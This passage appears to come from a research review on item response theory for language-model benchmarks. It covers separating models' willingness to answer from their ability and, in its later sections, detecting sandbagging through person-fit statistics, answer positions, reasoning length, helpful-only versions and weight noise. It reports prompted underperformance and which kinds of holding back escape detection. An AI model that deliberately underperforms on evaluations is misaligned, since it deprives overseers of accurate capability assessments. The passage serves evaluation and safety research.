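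A single anchor identifies less when discriminations can also vary. In an erratum to *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model*, San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2015) state that fixing all the parameters of one item identifies the respondents' abilities but not the parameters of the other items. By the same mirror-image argument, one perfect anchor would let an analyst rank language models by ability without learning how often models decline to answer each of the other items.

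### Exclusion variables

An exclusion variable changes willingness without changing ability, or the reverse. Suppose a new system prompt raises a model's pass rate from 0.45 to 0.60, and the analyst is sure it affects only willingness. Since ability is the same under both prompts, willingness must have risen by a third. This gives the ratio between the two willingness values but not the values themselves, so ability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. It would be 0.60 if the model attempted every item under the new prompt.

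The variable is more informative when declines are recorded. Suppose an encouraging prompt leads Model B to attempt 80 items, of which it gets 60 right and 20 wrong. Assuming its ability hasn't changed, it would get between 60 and 80 right if it had to answer every item, a narrower range than the 45 to 95 under the old prompt. The prompt also tests the two-step model. If B gives the same answers as before to its original 50 items, it got 15 of the 30 new ones right, whereas the two-step model with equally hard items predicted 27.

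It may be difficult to find a prompt that changes a model's willingness to answer without changing its ability. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with prompts that stated a scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should have answered only if its chance of being right was above t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should therefore have increased abstention without affecting knowledge. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt also limited replies to an answer or "I abstain", and by 5.5 points when it didn't. One model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of the items, such as abstaining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

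The line about "I abstain" had a much larger effect, increasing average abstention from 20 to 91 percent at t = 0.75. An exclusion variable must change willingness without changing ability. The line changed willingness, but some answers also changed between prompts, so it may have changed ability too. Larger models may be more suitable, since Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier experiment abstained more as t rose.

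The other kind of exclusion variable changes success. Liu, Li and Qin (2019), in *Full-semiparametric-likelihood-based inference for non-ignorable missing data*, define an instrument variable as one that may affect an outcome but, given the outcome, has no effect on whether it is missing. Hints might serve this purpose in a benchmark. Suppose Model B attempts a share s of the items it would get right and a share u of those it would get wrong, with or without hints. Without hints, it got 45 percent of all items right and 5 percent wrong, so

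0.45/s + 0.05/u = 1,

because the items it would get right and those it would get wrong together make up the whole test. If B gets 63 percent right and 2 percent wrong with hints, then

0.63/s + 0.02/u = 1.

The only solution is s = 0.75 and u = 0.125. If B had to answer everything without hints, it would therefore get 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent, right.

This assumption fails if hints make B more likely to answer even when they don't lead it to the right answer, because u would then be higher with hints. This may well happen, since Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that abstention depends on a model's confidence, which can rise without any improvement in its answer.

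### Independence and the shape of the curves

The two-step model's independence assumption is plausible when a filter blocks a whole topic before the AI system processes the question, but doubtful when the system declines because its confidence in an answer is low.

Researchers who treat refusals as missing data don't always assign them to the same type of missingness. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals as one cause of responses missing completely at random, but it also simulates items that trigger safety mechanisms as a case where whether a response is missing depends on what it would have been. In that simulation, the widely used IRT package *mirt* failed to return estimates.

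Sadinle and Reiter study a related assumption for surveys, that a person's answer to a question is independent of whether they skip it, given their other answers and which other questions they skip. They prove that a model with this assumption can fit any observed data perfectly, so the data can't show that the assumption is false. They recommend checking how much the conclusions change if it is. Model B's odds of success on attempted items are 9 to 1. If all the items are equally hard, independence implies the same odds on declined items, which gives B a total of 90. The total would be 75 if the odds on declined items were 1.5 to 1, and 50 if they were 1 to 9.

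Analysts can sometimes drop the independence assumption and rely instead on the exact form of their equations. Miao, Ding and Geng (2015) illustrate the danger of this in *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*. In benchmark terms, suppose a language model writes essays whose quality y is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and submits only some of them.

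| | Average quality | Chance of submitting an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Submits its better work | 1 | σ(y − 1.5) |
| Withholds its better work | 2 | σ(1.5 − y) |

In both cases, the model submits about 40 percent of its essays, and the submitted essays have the same distribution of quality, with an average of 1.5. One model has a sensible quality filter and the other is hiding its best work, but no one can tell from the submitted essays which is which.

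Knowing whether the model tends to submit its better or its worse essays would be enough to get a single answer. Replacing σ with the normal curve Φ would also be enough, because Miao and colleagues proved that all the parameters are then identified. But σ and Φ have very similar shapes and differ mainly in their extreme tails, where there are few data. The answer from Φ would therefore depend on a choice of curve that an analyst could hardly test with the data.

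*Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (Ma and Zhang, 2021) proves that some latent-variable models are identified even when missingness depends on the missing values. The model's equations must be correct. The variables must also divide into groups, each of which would identify its own parameters if fully observed, and each group must sometimes be fully observed. In a benchmark, this last condition requires some language models to answer every item in each group, so it fails if every language model refuses a set of requests.

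### Restricted loadings and known demands

A confirmatory model can rule out rotation by fixing some loadings at zero. The analyst might assume that ordinary chemistry questions depend only on ability, and that easy, harmless requests that sound dangerous depend only on willingness. Helpfulness and caution could then not replace ability and willingness, because ordinary questions would load 0.5 on both. The formal condition is that every matrix T that preserves the zeros only stretches or reverses each axis separately.

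The assumption fails if it takes skill to recognize that an alarming request is harmless, as Ai2's results for WildJailbreak suggest. A trait defined by such requests would combine willingness with reasoning. With only these two restrictions, the zeros select the axes without affecting the fit. A further restriction can be tested. For example, the analyst could also assume that ordinary biology questions don't depend on willingness. If letting these questions depend on it clearly improved the predictions, at least one of the zeros would be wrong.

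Known item demands also help separate willingness from ability. If annotators have already rated each item on a difficulty scale, the analyst can see how a single model's pass rate falls as demands rise. Suppose the pass rate is 0.80 on the easiest items and 0.40 at level 3. If willingness (w) is constant, it is 0.80, and ability (θ) is 3 because the model succeeds on half of its attempts at that level. An analyst who ignored willingness and took ability to be the level with a 50 percent pass rate would estimate it at about 2.5 (if the slope is 1).

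This fails if willingness also falls as demand rises, as in the table of three explanations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly criticize earlier propensity evaluations, in which a propensity can be confused with capability or refusal when situations vary in difficulty. Accurate annotations alone don't solve this, because they measure how hard an item is, not whether the model tried to solve it.

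### Forcing answers on a random subset

The most direct remedy is to make the model answer a random sample of the items it declined, so that the sample represents the rest. Suppose Model B has to answer 20 of its 50 declined items and gets 6 right. That suggests it would get about 15 of the 50 right, for a total of 60. The 95 percent interval for the total is 53 to 69, much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 45 to 95. The two-step model with equally hard items predicted 18 right answers out of 20, so 6 would be strong evidence against it.

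A random subset is useful when forcing an answer takes a lot of work, such as further training or a long search for a prompt that works. The subset should be random because if the analyst picked the items, or kept only those on which an answer was easy to force, the sample could be easier than the items left out.

Randomization ensures that the items are representative, but B might still decline, write the first thing that fits the format or deliberately answer incorrectly. On questions with four options, blind guessing would produce about 5 right answers out of 20, so B's 6 might reflect almost no knowledge. Correct guesses count toward the probability of success on the test, but would be little use to someone who needed the information and had no options to choose from. The prompt or training that forces an answer must also leave ability unchanged, just as an exclusion variable must.

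### What the data can test

The table lists the main assumptions. "Success on declined items" means how often a language model would have been right if it had genuinely tried.

| Assumption | What it fixes | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness is the same on every item, and earnest attempts at the easiest items always succeed | Willingness and ability, from passes and fails alone | Not from passes and fails; recorded declines can show that willingness varies |
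| Models never decline the anchor items, and the same ability governs the other items | Ability; also willingness, if the difficulty of the other items is known | Partly: different anchors should agree, but they may all be poor guides to the declined items |
| A variable changes willingness but not ability | Relative willingness and narrower bounds on ability | The change in willingness, yes; constant ability, only with earnest answers under both conditions |
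| A variable changes success but has no effect on declining, given the answer | Success on declined items | Only if the variable has at least three values, or with forced answers |
| Declining is independent of success, given the traits and item properties | Success on declined items | Not without forced answers or an exclusion variable |
| The curves have a known shape, such as Φ | Sometimes ability and the effect of quality on declining | Barely, because similar curves can give different answers |
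| Certain loadings are zero | The axes for ability and willingness | Only zeros beyond the minimum needed to fix the axes |
| Item demands are known, and willingness doesn't vary with them | Ability on the annotated scale, and willingness | Partly: the order of the demands, yes; an error shared by all items, no |
| The model makes earnest attempts when forced to answer a random subset | Success on declined items, within sampling error | Random choice is part of the design; earnest effort is not testable from the answers alone |

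## Fitting and checking models on few respondents

Even when an assumption identifies willingness and ability, the estimates can be poor if too few language models took the test. Psychometricians designed most IRT software for tests with many people and few items. The student data that Pohl and Becker analyzed had an average of about 2,300 answers per item. A benchmark might have 100 language models and 1,000 items. If the language models decline 60 percent of the time, the two-step model has to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from an average of 40 attempts.

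In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* found that adding items improved the estimates of ability but did little for the item parameters, while adding language models did the reverse. The correlation ρ between ability and willingness describes a population of language models, so estimating it well also takes more language models. If an analyst knew both traits exactly and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.11 to 0.47 with 100 language models, and from −0.33 to 0.75 with 12. (The usual method takes arctanh(0.3), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of language models, and converts back with tanh.) Even with 100 language models, the analyst couldn't tell whether the true correlation is below 0.3, the rough limit for ignoring declines.

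These intervals assume that the language models are unrelated, which they usually aren't. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If 100 language models were 20 families of five near-copies, the effective sample size would be closer to 20, and the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.66.

Running each language model many times doesn't increase the number of respondents. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 21 benchmarks from only 12 language models, with up to 32 runs per item. They report that 12 models were enough for stable difficulties, based on a check that left out one model at a time. That is believable for the one-parameter equation, which has a single number per item, especially because they picked models from every level of a public leaderboard.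 But an estimate of ρ from the same data would still be based on only 12 respondents.

### Which estimation tools cope

Jiang and colleagues tested how well IRT software handles tables with few respondents. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated responses under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four tools. One used marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over the unknown traits. Another used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters. The third used variational inference and the fourth a neural network, both approximations that run faster on big tables.

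Over 18,000 conditions, the classical tools sometimes became infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable tools could finish, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that whether the tools can be trusted depends on sample size and diagnostics. With 100 language models and 10,000 items, the classical tools may be infeasible and the scalable ones unreliable. There is little reason to expect the two-step model to do better, since it has more parameters than an ordinary IRT model.

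Non-normal ability distributions occur in practice. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, the fitted abilities had a skewness of −0.98, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, with a long tail of weak models.

Convergence problems can also occur with many respondents. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* used data from 2,211 language models, and the package *mirt* still failed on four of six benchmarks, all with more than 1,000 items. Causes include items that nearly every language model passes or fails and pairs of items with nearly identical responses. The paper's own algorithm finished on all six benchmarks, at least 41 times faster than the quickest alternative, but the published tests cover only one trait.

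### Infinite discriminations and priors

Suppose the 60 weakest language models fail an item and the 40 strongest pass it. The two-parameter equation then fits better as the discrimination a grows, so no finite value of a is best. For a language model whose ability is 0.1 above the cutoff between the two groups, the predicted chance of passing is 0.52 when a is 1, 0.73 when a is 10, and over 0.9999 when a is 100. A perfect split can easily happen by chance with few respondents, but among thousands of students some weak ones will pass and some strong ones will fail, which keeps a finite.

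A second trait makes this worse. A single cut can divide 12 language models into passes and fails in 22 ways if they are points on a line, while a straight line can divide them in 132 ways if they are points on a plane and no three are on the same line. The loadings of any item that matches one of these patterns have no finite best value, so a fit with two traits will tend to have this problem on more items than a fit with one.

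The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution set before fitting that makes extreme parameter values improbable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on each item's intercept. To test whether this helped, they split their language models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. They did this for ten random splits.

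| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, for example, if the top AdvBench items had an average discrimination of 4.0 in the first half, they would have averaged only about 1.1 in the second, so most of their apparent discrimination was due to chance. This is a serious problem when discriminations are used to choose items for a shorter test or to decide which items reflect willingness.

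However, the improvement overstates how much the priors helped. A prior pulls the estimates from both halves toward the same values, and one strong enough to override the data would retain 100 percent even though the analyst would learn nothing. This can't explain the whole improvement, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their priors left most of the parameters unchanged. Random halves also put some Qwen models in each half, so splitting by family would be a harder test.

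They also had trouble fitting richer equations. Without priors on discrimination, the two-parameter fits and everything more complicated reached the software's iteration limit for most benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter equation ended with a lower likelihood than the three-parameter one. The three-parameter equation is the four-parameter one with every ceiling set to 1, so the four-parameter maximum cannot be lower, and the software had failed to find it. The ceiling was the parameter that could account for refusals. The fits had up to about 5,000 parameters for about 170 language models.

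### Simulations with missing responses

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* also simulated three kinds of missing data, by default with 1,000 language models and 1,000 items. In the first, responses were missing completely at random, at rates up to 80 percent. Accuracy fell as more data went missing, but most of the methods did about equally well. In the second, the chance of a missing response rose with its row and column number. The results were similar, probably because the simulation had assigned abilities and difficulties without regard to position, so missingness was still unrelated to both.

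The third was meant to resemble items that trigger safety mechanisms. The simulation picked some items at random and hid every wrong answer on them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 language models would get such an item right. The table then has 300 passes, no fails and 700 blanks, so fitting only the visible responses makes the item look very easy. *mirt* failed here for this reason, but the paper's algorithm still ranked abilities accurately.

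The ranking can stay intact because the other items are complete. But the simulation imitates refusals poorly, since every simulated language model declines the same items and only when it would be wrong. The simulated models don't differ in willingness, so the simulation can't test whether a method recovers such differences.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) also reports good results when responses to items of some difficulties were more likely to be missing. With only 30 percent of the table visible, IRT kept a rank correlation above 0.95 with the true abilities, as long as each system had at least two items and each item at least three systems. This worked because the IRT equation already includes difficulty. The result doesn't carry over to a language model that declines because its own answer would be wrong, since the equation has no term for that.

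### A checking procedure

Before fitting real data, the analyst should simulate a table with known ability and willingness and with the same size, language-model families and approximate share of declines as the real one. The analyst draws θ and ω with a chosen ρ, say −0.4, generates attempts and right answers from the two-step equations, deletes the answers to declined items, and fits the result. Across 100 such tables, about 95 of the 95 percent intervals for ρ should contain −0.4. If only 80 do, the intervals are too narrow. Repeating this with ρ at 0 and 0.4 shows whether the fit can tell these values apart.

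Some of the simulations should break the assumptions on purpose, with skewed abilities or with language models that mostly decline questions they would get wrong. R-universe's *Monte Carlo Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Item Response Theory* describes a package that simulates several kinds of missing data, but none in which a response is missing because of what it would have been, so the analyst would have to write that part. Grading noise is also worth adding. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8 percent of Do-Not-Answer items and 25 percent of TruthfulQA items.

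If the simulations work, the next step is to fit the real data from many random starts. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* did this 50 times for each setting. On five benchmarks, the ability rankings were almost identical regardless of the start. On the sixth, MuSR, some comparisons between narrow and wide starting values had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.36. The paper describes this as stable, but the figures are about what would result if 48 pairs of runs agreed almost perfectly and two pairs gave nearly opposite rankings. An analyst who fitted the model only once could get one of the bad runs.

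When runs from different starting points end at different likelihoods, some have stopped at a local optimum, and the analyst can keep the run with the highest likelihood. It is more worrying if runs reach the same likelihood with different trait estimates, because the data then don't determine the traits. The four-axis index had this problem when repeated runs produced two sets of axes. With Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual check is R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1.

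The analyst then compares models, such as one trait, two traits with ρ fixed at 0, and two traits with ρ free. Criteria calculated on the fitted data can disagree when respondents are few. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' multidimensional fits, the AIC kept improving up to four traits, while the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, was best at two. It is safer to hide some cells before fitting, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench, and score each model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome in each hidden cell (a decline, a right answer or a wrong answer).

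Predicting hidden cells is an easy test, because the training data include the same language model's other responses and related models' responses to the same item. Holding out language models at random also leaves related models in the training data. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 language models were split at random into five parts, with one held out at a time, about 29 of the 36 Qwen models would be in the training data each time. Holding out whole families is harder and more informative. The analyst fits the item parameters to the other developers' models, estimates each held-out model's traits from half of its responses, and predicts the rest.

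Varying the priors shows which estimates come mostly from the data. With ρ at 0, the language model that attempted five items and got four right has an estimated ability of 0.68 if the prior standard deviation is 1, and 1.08 if it is 2. With 400 right out of 500, the estimate would change only from 1.37 to 1.38. The analyst should also vary the prior on ρ, particularly if some language models declined almost everything.

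The final report should give intervals for ρ and for each language model's ability and willingness. It's better to estimate ρ within the fit than to correlate the trait estimates afterward, because errors in those estimates pull the correlation toward zero. If the true ρ is 0.6 and the estimates of ability and willingness have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.38. The intervals assume that the equations are right, so the report should also show the worst-case bounds for forced answering alongside them.

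### Why good prediction isn't enough

A fit could pass every test on real data in this procedure and still split ability and willingness wrongly. The hidden cell for a declined item records only "decline", so it can be used to check whether the fit predicted the decline, but not whether it predicted what the answer would have been. The two rival explanations of Model B would both have an expected log-loss of 0.856 on new items of the same kind, even though they imply different numbers of correct answers if B had to answer everything.

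*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places language models and items on a map, where a shorter distance means a higher chance of success. On 100 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions, the map lowered log-loss on held-out responses from 0.354 to 0.332, and it helped in all ten tests. Luo and colleagues take this as support for predicting responses within that group of language models, but say that interpreting regions of the map needs other evidence.

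They also estimated a tendency to do better when the correct answer is, say, "Yes" or "A", which might distort scores. Removing it changed the rankings of 1,348 language models a great deal. A version of Phi-3-mini fell from 368th to 814th, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 539th to 97th, although their totals differed by only 14 right answers. Refitting from nearby starting points moved neither model by more than two places. That stability isn't evidence that the new order is an improvement, though it may be one, since the DeepSeek model is much larger.

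In a smaller experiment, Luo and colleagues compared such a correction with a direct measurement. They scored 17 language models twice, once by the option letter to which each model assigned the highest probability and once by the option text, with no letters shown. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. When they estimated each model's tendency to do better or worse on particular letters and removed it from the letter-based scores, the correlation fell to 0.88. The correction therefore did not reproduce the text-based ranking, although they point out that this ranking isn't the truth either.

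## Testing for withheld ability

A language model can underperform without declining any questions by giving wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but deliberately gets 30 of those wrong. It would then have 50 right answers, 50 wrong ones and no declines. The two-step model would therefore give a high estimate of its willingness and an ability estimate of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 instead of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

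Evaluators can search the responses for patterns that an honest model would rarely produce. They can also change the test or the model and see whether the score rises. They should first check that the answers came from the model being tested. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 filled in for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the software recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An evaluator who never read the log could mistake the weaker model's errors for Fable's.

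### Person-fit statistics

An honest model should pass most of the items that are easy for it and fail most of the hard ones. Person-fit statistics, which psychometricians use to detect cheating and careless answering, measure how far a set of responses departs from this. The analyst first adds up the log-probabilities of the responses at the model's estimated ability:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

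where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. Longer tests give lower values of l, so the analyst standardizes it:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l).

The expected value E(l) is Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)], and Var(l) is Σ P(1 − P)w², where w = ln(P / (1 − P)). A large negative l_z means the responses are improbable for a model of that ability.

Suppose two models each pass three of five items, and every item has a discrimination of 1. In the one-parameter equation, estimated ability depends only on the number of passes, so it is 0.59 for both models. The table gives the log-probability of each response in brackets.

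| Difficulty | Chance of a pass | Ordinary model | Suspicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.93 | Pass (−0.07) | Fail (−2.66) |
| −1 | 0.83 | Pass (−0.19) | Fail (−1.78) |
| 0 | 0.64 | Pass (−0.44) | Pass (−0.44) |
| 1 | 0.40 | Fail (−0.51) | Pass (−0.92) |
| 2 | 0.20 | Fail (−0.22) | Pass (−1.63) |
| Total (l) | | −1.43 | −7.43 |

At this ability, l has an expected value of −2.53 and a standard deviation of 1.107. The ordinary model's l_z is therefore 0.99 and the suspicious model's is −4.43.

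Among honest models that pass exactly three of these five items, about 1 in 720 would produce the suspicious pattern. Under a standard normal distribution, an l_z value this low would occur about five times in a million, but five items are too few for that approximation.

On long tests there is a different problem, because the analyst estimates ability from the same responses that the statistic is supposed to judge. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains why this makes l_z vary less than a standard normal variable however long the test is, so the usual cutoffs flag too few test-takers. The corrected statistic, l_z*, replaces Var(l) with

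Var(l) − (Σ P′w)² / I,

where P′ is the slope of each item's curve at the estimated ability and I is the test's information about ability. In the example, the correction only changes −4.43 to −4.52. It matters more when most of the items are much too easy or much too hard for the model.

A model can also have a low l_z without withholding ability. On medical benchmarks, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found that models with low estimated ability had improbable answer patterns much more often than stronger models. This may be because weak models guess, and a few lucky guesses on hard questions can make a pattern look suspicious.

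Another possible cause is contamination, where a model saw some of the test material in training and does better on those items than its ability predicts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked at which models agreed with the answer key on items where the key was probably wrong. Accidental contamination was one suggested explanation for an anomaly in the results, since Skywork-Reward V2 had trained on 40 million pairs of responses from related public data. The paper concludes that response data alone can't distinguish between the explanations.

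### Extra caution on HarmBench

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 direct requests from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a pass. They used system prompts to tell language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every request, some only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and some only to requests containing a trigger phrase.

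They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a range that included 10 percent of 171 ordinary models. The lowest 10 percent of a standard normal distribution falls below −1.28, so a cutoff based on that distribution would have flagged fewer of the ordinary models, as Sinharay's analysis suggests.

Person-fit statistics flagged 28 of 31 runs (90 percent) when the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 29 of 30 (97 percent) when it was cautious only after the trigger phrase, but only 11 of 31 (35 percent) when it was cautious throughout. A model that refuses more of everything looks like a naturally strict one, because its responses are consistent with a higher value of the trait.

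Comparing a model's results with its earlier ones can detect such a shift. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's trait from 40 items and flagged the model if the estimate had changed by more than the smallest difference detectable with 40 items. Uniform caution raised the trait by a median of 1.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. This test caught 84 percent of the uniformly cautious runs, and flagging runs that failed either test caught 94 to 97 percent of runs across all three kinds.

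The 10 percent false-alarm rate is for person-fit alone, and adding another test can only raise it. Even 10 percent is high if sandbagging is rare. If 5 of 100 models sandbagged selectively and person-fit caught 90 percent of them, it would flag 4 or 5 of those models and 9 or 10 of the 95 that did not sandbag.

The comparison also requires an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, and it assumes that the model hasn't changed since. One service's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6 percent of items, when the expected difference between repeated runs was 2.0 percent. If a company updates a model without renaming it, the resulting shift could look like sandbagging.

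This experiment detected a change in disposition. The trait was a tendency to refuse, the prompts increased it, and the models' HarmBench scores went up. No model tried to hide an ability, such as knowledge of chemistry, so the detection rates don't show how often person-fit would catch one that did. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that models following a prompt may be easier to catch than models that sandbag without being told to.

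### Below-chance scores and answer positions

A model that doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. It would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,300 tests. A model that knew 60 of the answers, avoided them all and guessed on the rest would get about 10 right, so such a low score is good evidence of withheld knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that clinicians have long used the same reasoning to identify patients who exaggerate their symptoms.

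In that pilot study, however, none of the small language models told to underperform scored significantly below chance. One of them, Llama-3-8B, favored certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) followed this up with 2,000 ten-option questions. When told to underperform, Llama chose option E 51 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent. When Cacioli rotated the options, Llama still chose E 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 72 percent when the correct answer was E and 4 percent when it was A.

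The instruction had little effect on the other two models' accuracy or choice of position, so the evidence for this signal comes from one small model. The signal can also miss less extreme cases. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli gave two Llama models a vaguer instruction, and their accuracy fell by about 8 points while their answers remained spread fairly evenly over the ten positions. Other unusual prompts might also make a model favor one position, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

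### Reasoning length as a sign of effort

Unusually short reasoning may be a sign that a model isn't trying. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, combined accuracy and reasoning length in one statistical model. For each language model and item,

P = Φ(a(θ − b)) and ln T = m − ks + error,

where T is the number of tokens of reasoning, m is the item's typical log length, s is the language model's "speed" and k is how strongly speed affects length on that item. Ability θ and speed s have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ.

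Xu and colleagues fitted this to more than 80 open models, some with two kinds of prompt, on 600 mathematics problems from four benchmarks. The correlation was strongly negative on every benchmark, meaning that better models wrote more, and it was stronger on harder benchmarks. On the three hardest benchmarks, adding response length reduced the average error in predicting unseen answers from 0.269 to 0.183.

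This is useful for ranking honest models, but it can make withheld effort harder to detect. If ρ is −0.8, a language model whose speed is one standard deviation above average has an expected ability of −0.8 before the analyst looks at its answers. A capable model that deliberately reasoned briefly would therefore get a lower ability estimate. The rankings for AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, show this effect. One Qwen model that got 14 right with an average of 5,922 tokens ranked above another that got 15 right with an average of 5,168.

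An analyst looking for low effort could instead compare each response's length with the length that the equation predicts. Suppose the equation predicts 2,000 tokens for a model on one item, the model writes 200, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then ln(200/2,000) / 0.5 = −4.6, so the response is 4.6 standard deviations shorter than predicted. A group of wrong answers this short would be worth investigating.

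But models also write less when a problem is too hard for them. Xu and colleagues suggest that AIME25 was so hard for some models that they failed to produce valid reasoning and gave wrong answers after fewer tokens. They also note that a model can reason at length and still get a hard problem wrong. Short reasoning is therefore weak evidence of unwillingness unless the model has solved similar problems before.

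### Asking the same questions under different conditions

An evaluator can give a model the same questions with and without a reason to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) did this with data-analysis questions. The system prompt said that the model would be modified if it scored high on a test of dangerous capabilities, and that it should therefore covertly underperform on such tests. The model's score when the questions were not labelled as such a test served as the baseline, so the comparison did not require knowing its true ability.

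Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without the label and 55 with it, including 30 it gets right only without the label and 5 only with it. If the label had no effect, those 35 changed answers should split about evenly. The chance that 5 or fewer would be right only with the label is about 1 in 90,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The score of 80 may still underestimate the model's ability, because the model might be holding back under both conditions. The paper presents its test as a measure of the propensity to sandbag, not as proof that a model has sandbagged on any particular evaluation.

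*Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild*, a post from August 2026, looked for models that underperform without being prompted to. The experimenters wrote two versions of each of 494 medical questions, one of which implied that the user was a bad person. In one pair, a woman whose husband has started slurring his words mentions either that she is organizing a charity drive or that she has been pocketing the donations.

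The experimenters removed every pair in which a model refused or wrote as much about ethics as about medicine. In the remaining pairs, models gave the bad users shorter answers with fewer pieces of advice, which lowered their scores. The advice they did give was no less accurate. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons, where a model can't answer more briefly, accuracy was the same for both kinds of user once the answers were readable. (Two Llama models did format their answers incorrectly more often for the bad users.)

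However, the effects were small and sometimes inconsistent, and according to the post, they could be partial refusals that the models didn't announce. An undetected difference between the two versions of a question could also explain them.

### Versions trained not to refuse

Some developers test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safety training. This can show whether the released version is refusing tasks it could do. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released version refused, but the helpful-only version fell well short of the capability needed, so the refusals were probably not hiding that ability.

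The result was different for a later model, with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placing the helpful-only version of Mythos within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed to have become too easy. Anthropic also gives outside testers model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

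Not every developer publishes such results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared companies' reports in July 2025. It listed some companies that had tested a helpful-only version, some that didn't mention one, and some that reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

A helpful-only version is still an imperfect anchor. Its training differs from the released model's, so its ability may differ too. Removing refusals also doesn't guarantee full effort. The experiment with medical questions had similar results in open models modified not to refuse, which suggests that something other than the tendency to refuse shortened the answers.

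### Noise in the weights

Random changes to a model's weights should usually make it perform worse. But if the model is holding back, they might disrupt the cause of that behavior before they destroy the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* by adding noise to the weights at 100 strengths, with five random draws at each. They divided the highest accuracy among the noisy copies by the accuracy without noise.

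This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to answer correctly, and between 1.18 and 10.29 for models prompted to underperform. It can exceed 1 even for an honest model because the best of about 500 noisy copies will often beat the original by luck. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96 percent of the time on models it hadn't been trained on.

Noise can produce a high ratio without recovering much ability. If a model avoids the right answers on a four-option test and scores 5 percent, noise that leaves it guessing at random will raise its score to 25 percent, a ratio of 5. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. In one experiment, Mistral Large got 67 percent of 30 GSM8K problems right when given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Two noisy copies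 got all 30 right.

Later results were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), an audit by the UK AI Security Institute, found that testers could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from honest ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model can underperform undetected when testers push it to.

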